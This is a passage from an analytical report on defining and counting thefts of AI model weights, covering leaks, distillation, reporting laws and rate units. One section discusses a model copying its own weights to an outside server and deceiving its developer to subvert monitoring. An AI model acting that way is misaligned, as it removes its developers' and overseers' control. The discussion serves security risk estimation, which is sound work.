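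Unauthorized use of a restricted model is further from theft. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model can find software vulnerabilities, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026). Suppose someone outside the approved group logs in with an approved customer's account. He can now use the ability that Anthropic wanted to restrict, so the harm could be serious. But his requests still go through Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic can close the account. If he had stolen the weights, he could run the model without those systems, and Anthropic could not cut off his access.

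*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly notes that users who trick a model with clever prompts may get unsafe behavior for a while but don't get a "fully unconstrained copy". Estimates should therefore count unauthorized use separately from weight theft. Unauthorized use may still involve a foothold. A contractor's account on the developer's internal systems is a foothold, but a customer's account isn't, because it belongs to the customer.

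News stories about restricted models also need careful reading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that an accidental data leak at Anthropic in March 2026 revealed the existence of a new model. The model itself was not leaked.

### Imitating a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs so that it imitates that model. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for distillation by outsiders who often have covert or indirect access and break the developer's terms of use. These outsiders see only the model's answers.

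Some people also call it theft to extract a model's capabilities through user accounts. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of doing this to Claude with large networks of accounts, and the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, puts the accusation under "AI Model Theft". RAND's study covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, which could include this kind of extraction too. Frontier Model Forum calls one method, in which users get a model to write out its reasoning, "Chain-of-Thought Exfiltration", so someone searching for cases of exfiltration would find it alongside thefts of files.

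Distillation shares an important harm with weight theft, because the imitator can end up with much of the model's ability and none of its safety measures. But the imitator gets less than a thief would, because the imitation has different weights and its quality depends on how many answers the imitator collected and how much computing they can afford.

The defenses also have little in common. For example, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 750 million words, or roughly 4.5 gigabytes of text. That is less than 1/400 the size of a two-terabyte weight file, and it leaves through the developer's public interface, so a limit on outgoing traffic from the research network would not stop it.

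Distillation is also hard to count because, unlike the theft of a file, it happens gradually, with each extra thousand answers slightly improving the imitator's training set. Honest customers use the same methods for harmless purposes, so even the developer may not know which accounts to include. Estimates of distillation should state their own measure, such as the number of answers collected in breach of the terms of service, and stay separate from counts of stolen models.

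### A model that copies itself out

Some researchers worry that a model might copy its own weights, which is usually called self-exfiltration. The discussion of weight theft in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes the possibility that a model decides to copy its weights to an external server. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) lists "human and AI insiders" among the adversaries that a developer's security must match.

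The definition of weight exfiltration covers a model that copies its own weights because, unlike many ordinary definitions, it doesn't specify who makes the copy. An estimate of the chance that "a person or group obtains" the weights would exclude a model that copied itself to a rented server, although the developer would have lost control of the weights just as completely. The harm could even be worse, since there might be no human to negotiate with or arrest.

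Self-exfiltration should therefore be part of the total but have its own rate. A model starts out on machines that hold its weights, so it resembles an insider more than a hacker. The past behavior of hackers is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would try to escape. A developer may also run thousands of copies of one model. If one copy is inclined to escape, the others may be too, so treating each copy as an independent risk could be badly wrong. The rate could also change abruptly when the developer replaces the model.

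If an outsider takes over an AI agent and orders it to send him the weights, the theft belongs on the outsider's path, because his takeover was the first unauthorized event. If researchers test a model with a fake weight file and it sends the file to a fake outside server, this does not count as exfiltration, because no real weights were sent. The test is still useful evidence about how often a model would try to exfiltrate weights.

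### Stolen techniques

A thief can also do great damage without taking the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the know-how behind AI systems "algorithmic insights". One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterward considerably more useful.

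When someone steals model weights or insights, the developer can lose its lead, and a less careful group might build something dangerous. But only someone who can train models gains much from a stolen insight, so the two kinds of theft are useful to different people.

Nobody could count thefts of insights as reliably as one might hope to count thefts of weight files, because the evidence also differs. A conversation that gives away an insight leaves no log. If a competitor starts using the same technique a year later, it may have stolen the idea or discovered it independently, and an outsider often can't tell which.

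Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. At such a company, a single rate for the theft of "AI secrets" would not describe the risk to either. Thefts of insights should be counted separately, though a theft of weights may belong in both counts because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

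People easily confuse leaks of source code with leaks of model weights. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. Futurism's *Rules For Thee*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the leak exposed techniques for making the model act as an autonomous agent but no customer data and no weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times* says that competitors now have a blueprint for the tool. The incident counts as a leak of insights but not as a theft, since Anthropic published the code itself. Yet Futurism and an OECD headline both describe the leaked material as the source code of an "AI model", so a count of model leaks based on such descriptions would wrongly include this incident.

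### One total or several

The argument for a broad definition is that the harm doesn't depend on how the weights got out. Once LLaMA was on 4chan, a criminal could use it whether a hacker or a careless researcher had put it there. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare the risks of stolen closed weights to those of openly released ones. A government preparing for the misuse of a powerful model wants to know how many such models are out of their developers' control, and it could miss most of them if it counted only thefts by intruders.

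This argument is strong for leaks by recipients, insider thefts and self-exfiltration, all of which leave someone or something with an uncontrolled copy. It is weaker for distillation and stolen techniques, where the thief still has to build a model, and for unauthorized use, which the developer can stop. The harm also varies among full copies. A torrent makes a model available to everyone, including researchers who will study its flaws, while a secret theft by a state gives it to one very capable organization.

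The case for a narrow definition is that thefts by intruders and leaks by recipients have different causes and different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each face 0.01 thefts a year by intruders, and that two of them also send weights to outside recipients, who leak them 0.5 times a year per developer. Together the ten expect 0.1 thefts and 1 leak a year, an average of 0.11 events per developer per year. This average overstates the risk elevenfold for the eight developers that share nothing, whose true rate is 0.01, and understates it almost fivefold for the two that share weights, whose true rate is 0.51. If all ten halved their rate of thefts by intruders, the average would fall by less than 5%, and someone watching only the average might conclude that the security work had achieved nothing.

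The narrow definition leaves very few known cases, or none, so an analyst may be tempted to include LLaMA and Mistral just to have some data. These cases show what happens when a developer gives its weights to outsiders, but they provide almost no evidence about how well a developer can keep intruders away from weights it never shares.

It is better to count thefts by intruders and insiders, leaks by recipients, and self-exfiltrations separately, because an analyst can always add the counts together. Splitting a total requires the details of every case, which a published total usually leaves out. A government that wants the number of uncontrolled copies can add the separate counts, provided that each case involves a full copy and nobody counts the same escape twice. A developer deciding between tighter server security and stricter customer vetting needs the separate figures.

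## Occurred, detected, disclosed or attributed

Analysts who agree on what counts as a theft can still report different totals if they require different evidence for counting one. A thief can copy a model without anyone noticing, and a developer that does notice may not disclose it. An estimate can use any of four evidence standards, counting thefts that occurred, were detected, were disclosed or were attributed.

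- Under the "occurred" standard, an event counts if it happened, whether or not anyone but the culprit knows.
- Under "detected", somebody else must have found out. This is usually the developer's security staff, but it could be a cloud provider or a government agency.
- Under "disclosed", the public must also have learned of the event, in enough detail to tell what kind of event it was.
- Under "attributed", somebody must also have publicly identified the culprit and given reasons.

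Each standard adds a condition to the one before, so the count can't rise from one standard to the next. If an intelligence agency knows who carried out a theft but the public never hears about it, the theft is detected under these definitions but neither disclosed nor attributed.

The LLaMA leak counts as disclosed but not attributed, because press accounts don't identify the uploader. The Mistral leak is harder to classify, because the company's chief executive blamed a customer's employee without naming anyone. An analyst would have to decide whether that is specific enough to count as attribution.

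A count of disclosed compromises also depends on when it is made, because the public may learn of a compromise long after the developer does. A breach at OpenAI in 2023 became public only in 2024, so a list of disclosed events for 2023 was longer at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2023. The gap can be much shorter when somebody posts a stolen model on a message board, since the developer and the public may then find out within hours of each other.

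### Stages against standards

With four stages and four standards, an analyst can produce sixteen counts for the same companies. The next table shows the expected number of events for each combination, using the earlier example of eight developers observed for five years. It assumes that half of all events are detected, a fifth of the detected events become public, and half of the public ones are attributed. All these numbers are illustrative.

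| Event | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed | Attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Research-network access | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight access | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Weight exfiltration | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

The largest number is more than a thousand times the smallest, although both cover the same firms over the same five years. The real shares would differ from row to row. An intruder who moves terabytes of data is probably easier to notice than one who reads an employee's email. A company may also be more reluctant to admit losing its best model than losing a password.

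The statement "there has been no known theft of model weights" puts a zero in this grid's cell for disclosed weight exfiltration. The attributed cell beside it must then also be zero, but the other fourteen remain open. Bengio and colleagues found no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft, and that wording clearly places their finding in the same disclosed cell. If a developer's head of security says "we know of no theft", the zero belongs under "detected" and covers only that company. Readers can easily take either quoted statement to mean that no theft has occurred.

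In the example, the chance that at least one theft occurs in the five years is 30%, and the chance that none becomes public is exp(−0.036), or about 96%. An observer who sees no public thefts has therefore learned very little about whether any occurred. A count of zero public thefts does put an upper limit on the true rate, but the limit is loose when most thefts stay secret.

### Reasoning from silence

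People sometimes conclude that no compromise has occurred because they think they would have heard about one. The Washington Times (2024) reports an example from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies and was investigating security at leading AI companies in coordination with the State Department. An insider told the firm about a conversation between an AI worker and a security official at one of the companies. The official said the company wasn't worried about Chinese theft because it hadn't seen any models emerge in China that resembled its own work.

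The story passed through several people before it reached the newspaper, which doesn't name the company, and the official may have put the point more carefully. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, describes the same reasoning about public leaderboards, which rank models by their results. By that reasoning, if no model from China scores as well as a company's own, nobody there can have stolen it.

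The argument needs four premises:

1. A Chinese group that stole the weights would release the model, or something based on it, to the public.
2. It would have done so by now.
3. The released model would resemble the original.
4. The company would notice the resemblance.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the first is the weakest. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee gives several reasons for a thief to keep a model private. Selling access would probably be unprofitable, because the thief would have to compete on price with a developer that has more computers and runs them more cheaply. A government could instead remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work, or use it for the government's own AI research. If the theft became public, it would harm the government's relations with other countries,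 and the victim would probably tighten its security, which could make a second theft harder. Banerjee argues from incentives and doesn't cite cases, but the official's argument relied on incentives too.

The fourth premise is more plausible. Banerjee thinks a developer could easily recognize its own model if somebody offered it to the public. For example, the developer could train the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any model it suspects is a copy. But this makes the first premise even weaker, since a thief who expects the developer to recognize the model has another reason to hide it.

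The third premise fails if the thief uses the stolen model to speed up research and eventually releases a model of its own. An outsider would see only that a competitor was improving quickly, which could have an innocent explanation. The second premise depends on how long ago the theft happened, which the official could not know for a theft he hadn't detected.

A little arithmetic shows how much the silence is worth. Let p be the chance of a theft that the official would have given before checking for similar models, and let v be the chance that a thief would have shown the model in public by now. Suppose also that nobody would produce a similar model without stealing it. The total chance of seeing no similar model is then 1 − pv, and the part of it in which a theft took place is p(1 − v). After seeing no similar model, the chance of a theft is

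p(1 − v) ÷ (1 − pv)

If p is 20% and v is 90%, the chance of a theft falls to 2.4%, which should reassure the official. If v is 10%, it only falls to 18%. Silence is therefore strong evidence against a theft by activists who want everyone to have the model, which Banerjee considers unlikely but possible. It is weak evidence against a theft by a spy agency, which is the kind the official should worry about.

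The same formula applies to other kinds of missing evidence. If a company keeps complete records of the data leaving its network, a theft over the network would probably show up in them, so v is high and clean records are reassuring. The official's argument would have been much stronger if he had cited such records.

If a model that closely resembled the company's had appeared in China, that would also have been weak evidence of theft. Its makers might have stolen the weights, but they might instead have distilled the original or reached the same results independently.

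### What developers have to report

A legal duty to report thefts would provide better evidence than the absence of reports. Several rules now impose such a duty on AI developers, but each defines the reportable event differently. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the Californian and European rules.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. It applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal website, one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Kodama and Chen also read the requirement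 of death or injury as applying to unauthorized access. A theft of weights that causes no death or bodily injury is therefore not this kind of incident.

The law shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, the law doesn't apply this deadline to a theft that has yet to hurt anyone, because the event must already be a critical safety incident.

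New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law, including the condition about death or injury. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

The injury condition was added late. According to the National Law Review, the version that New York's legislature first passed also covered theft of weights, unauthorized access to them and their inadvertent release, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a dangerous model could easily have met that test without any injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the governor negotiated amendments with lawmakers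 and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The final version brought several definitions into line with California's.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, while Meta has declined to sign the Code. Signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", according to the text reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). They must also report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model's involvement led to such a breach. The Code has separate deadlines for deaths and for serious harm to health, so signatories must report a serious breach even if it injures no one.

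The Code also uses "exfiltration" more broadly than most people would. Its glossary defines the term as "access or transfer" of the weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorized actor, so it covers an intruder who only opens the weight files as well as one who takes the whole model. In the grid above, an analyst who read the Code's "exfiltrations" as thefts would expect 1.2 thefts instead of 0.36.

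The Code probably covers a theft that causes no further harm, because it names weight exfiltration and gives it its own deadline, which would make little sense if ordinary thefts didn't count. Some doubt remains because the Code's glossary gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. The list includes serious harm to property or the environment, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A developer might argue that copying a file without removing the original doesn't harm property. The Commission's draft doesn't settle this because it leaves out general-purpose models, and the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, according to Latham & Watkins'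 *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

The fourth rule protects investors. Adopted in July 2023 by the SEC, the American securities regulator, it requires a publicly traded company to disclose any cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material, which roughly means important to an investor. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* points out that the deadline of four business days runs from that determination. The company must make the determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no fixed number of days for doing so.

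The SEC rule covers only companies with publicly traded shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so earlier incidents at the company would not have led to a filing under the rule.

### One theft under four rules

Suppose an intruder copies the full weights of a developer's best model to a rented server. The developer is a publicly traded American company that has signed the European Code. Its model is large enough to be covered by both state laws and is sold in all three places. The company's security team finds proof of the copy on Monday, March 1, 2027, and nobody has been hurt.

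| Rule | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Report of this theft? | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | It results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | No | No, but state leaders get an anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
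| EU Code of Practice | It is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness | Very probably, by March 6 | The Code doesn't require it |
| SEC rule | The company determines that it is material | 4 business days from that determination | Only if the company finds it material | Yes |

If the company's lawyers decide on Thursday, March 4, that the theft is material, the SEC filing is due on Wednesday, March 10. A company whose main business is selling access to one family of models would find it hard to call the theft of its best model immaterial. A conglomerate that earns most of its money elsewhere might have a better case that the theft is immaterial, so the same theft could lead to a filing at one company and not at another.

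Even with a filing, an analyst might not know which event to count. The company must describe the "material aspects of the nature, scope, and timing of the incident" (quoted in Pillsbury's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*), but it could perhaps do so by mentioning stolen intellectual property without mentioning weights. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) also describes a narrow exception for cases in which disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A foreign state's theft of a powerful model seems a plausible candidate. And a filing doesn't always correspond to one intrusion, because the rule treats "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" as a single incident (Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*).

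The two state laws might still apply later. If somebody used the stolen copy in an attack that August and a person died, the developer would have to report the March theft because it had resulted in a death. But the developer can't monitor a copy on somebody else's machines, so it may never learn that the attack used its model. If a foreign government stole the model and quietly used it for research, the theft would probably never enter either state's records.

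The state laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the theft wouldn't count because a person, not the model, copied the file. The laws count more than $1 billion in lost property as such harm only if the loss comes from something the model does, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's law also doesn't treat a fall in the value of equity as a loss of property, so a collapse in the developer's share price wouldn't count.

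The result could be different if the model copied itself out. Both state laws count cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and they don't require an injury. California and New York could therefore receive a report when a model escapes by deceiving its developer but not when a hacker steals the same model.

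All four rules depend on what the developer knows. If the security team had never noticed the copy, none of the rules would have led to a report, so a regulator that received every legally required report would count, at most, the detected events. The public would see still fewer, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature, and New York has a similar exemption. New York's yearly summary will combine the incidents that a state office has reviewed. If the first summary, in 2028, lists no thefts of weights, readers will know only that the office had reviewed no theft that injured somebody.

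### Strict and loose standards

An analyst who counts only thefts that a developer or government has publicly confirmed will include few false cases. The count will be too low, but the analyst can present it as a minimum.

A looser standard counts more real thefts but also more rumors. The Washington Times also quotes Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, who says that what American developers build is "just being stolen on a routine basis". If Harris is right, the official's confidence was badly misplaced. But he doesn't specify whether thieves took weights or techniques, or how many times. Gladstone reasonably withheld the companies' names to protect its sources, so outsiders can't derive a number of thefts from the claim. The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's assessment didn't explicitly represent the government's views.

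Ignoring all such claims would be a mistake. Many of the experts RAND interviewed knew of state attacks that had never become public, and a strict standard excludes much of what such people could contribute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five thefts have occurred. A strict analyst who requires public confirmation finds one in ten, so the expected count is 0.5. A loose analyst hears about three of the five and also accepts six false rumors, for a count of nine. The loose count is proportionally closer to the truth, but only because the missed thefts partly offset the false rumors. The loose analyst can't tell which three of the nine are real, so the list is a poor guide to how thieves get in or which companies they choose. If journalists became more interested in the subject, the number of rumors could double without any additional thefts.

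It therefore makes sense to publish separate lists of confirmed and suspected cases, count only the confirmed ones, and give the source of each suspicion. Anyone with better evidence can then move a case from one list to the other. The European Code's "suspect with reasonable likelihood" is a workable threshold for the suspected list, though analysts could still disagree about what is reasonable.

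Estimates of what has occurred need one more step. If d is the share of thefts that somebody detects and s is the share of detected thefts that become public, then

thefts that occurred ≈ disclosed thefts ÷ (d × s)

With d at 0.5 and s at 0.2, as in the grid, each public theft stands for about ten real ones. The shares are guesses, but stating them lets readers substitute their own. The method fails when no theft has become public, because zero divided by any share is zero. An analyst who starts from Bengio and colleagues' count of zero therefore has to estimate the rate of thefts another way, for example by multiplying the probabilities of each step from foothold to exfiltration.

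## Firm-years, campaigns and attempts

To turn a count of compromises into a rate, an analyst has to divide it by something. Four units are useful, and each suits a different reader.

- The firm-year suits a developer that wants to judge its own exposure.
- A campaign is a set of intrusions by one actor with a common aim over a limited period, often against several victims. Someone who studies a particular adversary wants to know how many campaigns it runs and how many succeed.
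- An attempt is one actor's effort against one developer, whether or not it succeeds. The share of attempts that succeed is a test of the developer's defenses.
- A calendar year suits a government that fears a leak from any firm and doesn't much care which one.

### Eight firms over five years

Suppose analysts watch eight firms for five years, during which twelve campaigns target them. Campaign A enters six of the firms in year 2. Campaigns B and C, run by different groups, both enter a seventh firm in year 4. The other nine campaigns fail, and nobody gets into the eighth firm.

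A compromise here is one campaign gaining a foothold at one firm, though the arithmetic would be the same if it meant weight exfiltration instead. There are eight compromises, six by A and one each by B and C.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many compromises were there per firm-year? | 8 ÷ 40 | 0.20 |
| What share of firm-years included a compromise? | 7 ÷ 40 | 17.5% |
| How many campaigns succeeded per year? | 3 ÷ 5 | 0.6 |
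| In what share of years did somebody enter at least one firm? | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| What share of campaigns succeeded? | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| What share of firms ever suffered a compromise? | 7 ÷ 8 | 87.5% |

A journalist could truthfully write that hackers broke into seven of the eight firms, or that three years out of five passed without a break-in.

The first two answers differ because the seventh firm suffered two compromises in one year. A security team that has to respond to every compromise needs the rate of 0.20, while a board that wants to know how often a firm is compromised at least once in a year needs the 17.5%.

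The 87.5% figure is hard to use without knowing the period it covers. It might be low over one year, and would probably approach 100% over thirty years even if the firms' security were good.

The 25% depends on counting all nine failures, and outsiders rarely hear about every failure. If just four had become public, the analysts would have reported that three campaigns out of seven succeeded, or 43%. The rates per firm-year and per calendar year would have stayed the same, because failures are not used to calculate them.

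A campaign also counts as successful if it enters just one firm, so its chances improve with the number of firms it tries. If each firm repels 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a campaign against one firm succeeds 10% of the time. A campaign against all eight succeeds 57% of the time, since the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or 43%. A spy agency that would accept any of the eight models therefore has much better odds than one that wants a particular model, even against the same defenses.

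### When one campaign enters many firms

The government's figure can't be worked out from the rate of 0.20 alone. Eight firms at 0.20 each give 1.6 expected compromises a year. If the firms were independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 1 − exp(−1.6), or 80%. In the history above, only 40% of years had at least one compromise.

The analysts know that this gap arose because a single campaign caused six of the eight compromises. Bad luck could also produce a gap like this in a short record, since even if the true chance were 80%, two or fewer affected years out of five would occur about 6% of the time. Counting campaigns instead of compromises gives a much better estimate. At 0.6 successful campaigns a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%.

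When compromises cluster, fewer years have any, but those years have more of them. The two affected years averaged four compromises each, whereas the independent model predicts an average of two in years with at least one. A government that could cope with one leaked model at a time might prefer compromises to be independent, even though leaks would then occur in twice as many years.

A single developer can use the 0.20 rate regardless of whether other firms' compromises cluster, because clustering doesn't change its own expected number of compromises. Clustering still matters to it for two reasons. First, a compromise at another firm is evidence about its own risk that year. In this history, when a firm suffered a compromise, each of the other firms had on average a 61% chance of suffering one in the same year, compared with 17.5% in a year picked at random. Second, the 0.20 rate rests on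 less evidence than eight compromises would suggest, since it would have been 0.05 without campaign A.

Operation Aurora, like the later SolarWinds hack, was a real campaign of this kind. In January 2010, Google announced that it had detected an attack from China on its corporate network the month before, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. It said they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, several of them in technology.

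Aurora counts as one campaign and at least 21 attempts. The number of compromises is unclear from Google's announcement, because attackers can target a company without getting in. The year assigned to Google's own case also depends on whether the analyst dates events by detection (2009) or disclosure (2010).

A better-documented campaign shows that the count also depends on how repeat break-ins are treated. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, part of a public catalogue of hackers' methods, describes how the group APT41 broke into the networks of at least six American state governments between May 2021 and February 2022. In at least two cases, the group got back in after the victim had removed it. This was one campaign with at least six victims, and it involved at least six compromises, or at least eight if returns are counted separately.

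### One accident or three meltdowns

Nuclear statisticians have had the same argument about Fukushima. The tsunami of March 11, 2011, led to meltdowns in three reactors at one plant, which analysts can count as one accident or three. The usual unit of exposure is the reactor-year, which works like a firm-year.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core damage events in the history of nuclear power if Fukushima is one event, and five if it is three, over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Over 15,000 reactor-years, that is one event per 5,000 reactor-years or one per 3,000. Over 10,000, it is one per 3,333 or one per 2,000. In both cases, counting Fukushima as three events instead of one raises the rate by two-thirds.

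The choice matters less when there are more events. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counts ten core meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 1,450. The count includes partial meltdowns, such as those that released little radiation, and treats Fukushima as one event. Counting Fukushima as three would give twelve, or one per 1,208, which raises the rate by only 20%. For thefts of frontier model weights, the choice could triple the estimated rate. None has been confirmed so far, so a first campaign that took weights from three developers would count as either one theft or three.

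Escobar Rangel and Lévêque chose their broad definition partly because an insurer could use it to price the loss of a reactor and the cost of cleaning it up. That purpose fits poorly with their decision to count Fukushima once, since the operator lost three reactors. They also divide accidents by reactor-years, even though one accident can involve several reactors. Someone living beside a plant would want the rate per plant-year. If plants had 2.5 reactors each on average (an invented figure), 14,500 reactor-years would be 5,800 plant-years, and ten accidents would be one per 580 plant-years.

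Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also criticize a 2011 French newspaper article that counted four exploded reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,000 reactor-years. The article multiplied that rate by 143 European reactors and 30 years, got 1.22, and concluded that an accident in Europe was certain. They call the method flawed because it gives a figure above 1.

The 1.22 is defensible as an expected number of exploding reactors, but it isn't a probability. If reactors failed independently, it would correspond to a 71% chance of at least one explosion. The three reactors at Fukushima were plainly not independent, however, and counting them as one accident halves the expected number to 0.61 and lowers the chance to 46%. The article counted reactors and misread the result as a probability, but readers who wondered whether Europe would have a nuclear accident needed the calculation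 that counts accidents.

Counting by calendar period avoids the problem, because three meltdowns in the same week fall in the same year. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reports that, in five random years, the historical chance of an accident at level 7, the highest on the international scale, is 14%, and the chance of one at level 4 or above is 67%. These figures suit a government concerned about reactors anywhere, but they would be a poor guide for the owner of one reactor and would become outdated if the number of reactors doubled.

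Studies that use the same unit can still disagree about which events to count. Rose and Sweeting (2016) also analyzed past core-melt accidents and found one per 3,704 reactor-years, well under half the rate that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents, so Rose and Sweeting relied on data from a newspaper and an energy researcher. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events with Fukushima as one, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque do, but divides by the 19,000 reactor-years accumulated by the end of 2021. Its rate of one per 1,900 is lower than theirs only because it includes more years, in which there were no further meltdowns.

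### Where a campaign begins and ends

Campaigns are usually harder to count than reactors, because where one campaign ends and the next begins is a matter of judgment. MITRE ATT&CK uses the word for any group of intrusions over a specific period that share targets and objectives, and the group can be a single break-in. It counts criminals holding one network to ransom over five days as one campaign, and it also counts espionage against industries on five continents as one.

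The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) covers hacking between pairs of rival states. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) describes an earlier version, which grouped incidents into larger units called "disputes". An incident is an individual event with a specific objective, lasting hours, days or weeks. A dispute is a campaign that can contain several incidents and forms part of a wider strategy. For example, Stuxnet, the malware that the United States used against Iran, was an incident within the Olympic Games dispute, which also included espionage with other malware.

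DCID has since grown. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, version 2.0 contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, and a single operation between states can include many cyberattacks. Using 433 as the number of break-ins would therefore undercount them, even for the operations that the dataset covers.

MITRE ATT&CK and DCID would also include different campaigns. MITRE ATT&CK lists several by unidentified attackers. DCID requires at least two verifiable sources that attribute the event to a state, and Valeriano and Maness wait at least a year before coding an event so that the evidence is less likely to change. DCID also leaves out ordinary criminals, so if a gang broke into six AI developers, MITRE ATT&CK might list the campaign but DCID would not.

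Other databases make different choices again:

- The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) defines an event as a "single or cumulative" unauthorized effort, so one entry could be one break-in or a long series.
- The CyberPeace Institute's *Data & Methodology* creates a record for each sector that a campaign hits, not for each victim. Campaign A would be a single record if all eight firms were in the same sector.
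- The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* stores the same incidents in several formats, and in some of them one incident takes up several rows. An analyst has to count the incident identifiers, since counting rows could turn campaign A into six incidents.

A critic of campaign counts could add that the boundaries between campaigns depend on attribution. To put two intrusions in one campaign, an analyst has to believe that the same actor, or cooperating actors, carried out both. That belief can change years later. In 2020, researchers noticed similarities between three espionage operations called Dream Job, North Star and Interception. By 2022, MITRE ATT&CK reports, they were treating Dream Job as an umbrella term for all three, so the same intrusions would count as one campaign instead of three.

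Analysts sometimes report overlapping activity as separate campaigns. Researchers found that Operation Spalax, a campaign against Colombian organizations, shared some infrastructure with earlier activity, including a campaign that others had attributed to a known group. They saw enough differences to report it separately, though another team could reasonably have merged the two.

Shared objectives are no easier to establish. MITRE ATT&CK's definition of a campaign requires the intrusions to have common goals, yet it lists the APT41 break-ins as a campaign and gives their goals as unknown. EuRepoC, a European repository of cyber incidents, goes further and requires an overarching strategic objective. An outsider usually has to infer that objective from the choice of victims, which the campaign label was partly supposed to explain.

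The eight-firm history shows how much this matters. Investigators might later find that B and C were a single operation by one group, which entered the seventh firm once. Or they might find that A was two groups that happened to exploit the same flaw, each entering three firms.

| Measure | As first reported | If B and C were one | If A was two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns per year | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
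| Share of campaigns that succeeded | 25% | 18% | 31% |
| Compromises per firm-year | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Firm-years with a compromise | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Years with a compromise somewhere | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The last two rows don't depend on who was responsible, so they are worth publishing alongside any campaign count. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the campaign as the only unit. It doesn't justify abandoning campaigns, because an analyst who ignores them would again predict a compromise somewhere in 80% of years. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, a 2026 article on measuring cyber conflict, sensibly measures at the level of campaigns but states its boundary conditions, so that others can at least apply the same rule.

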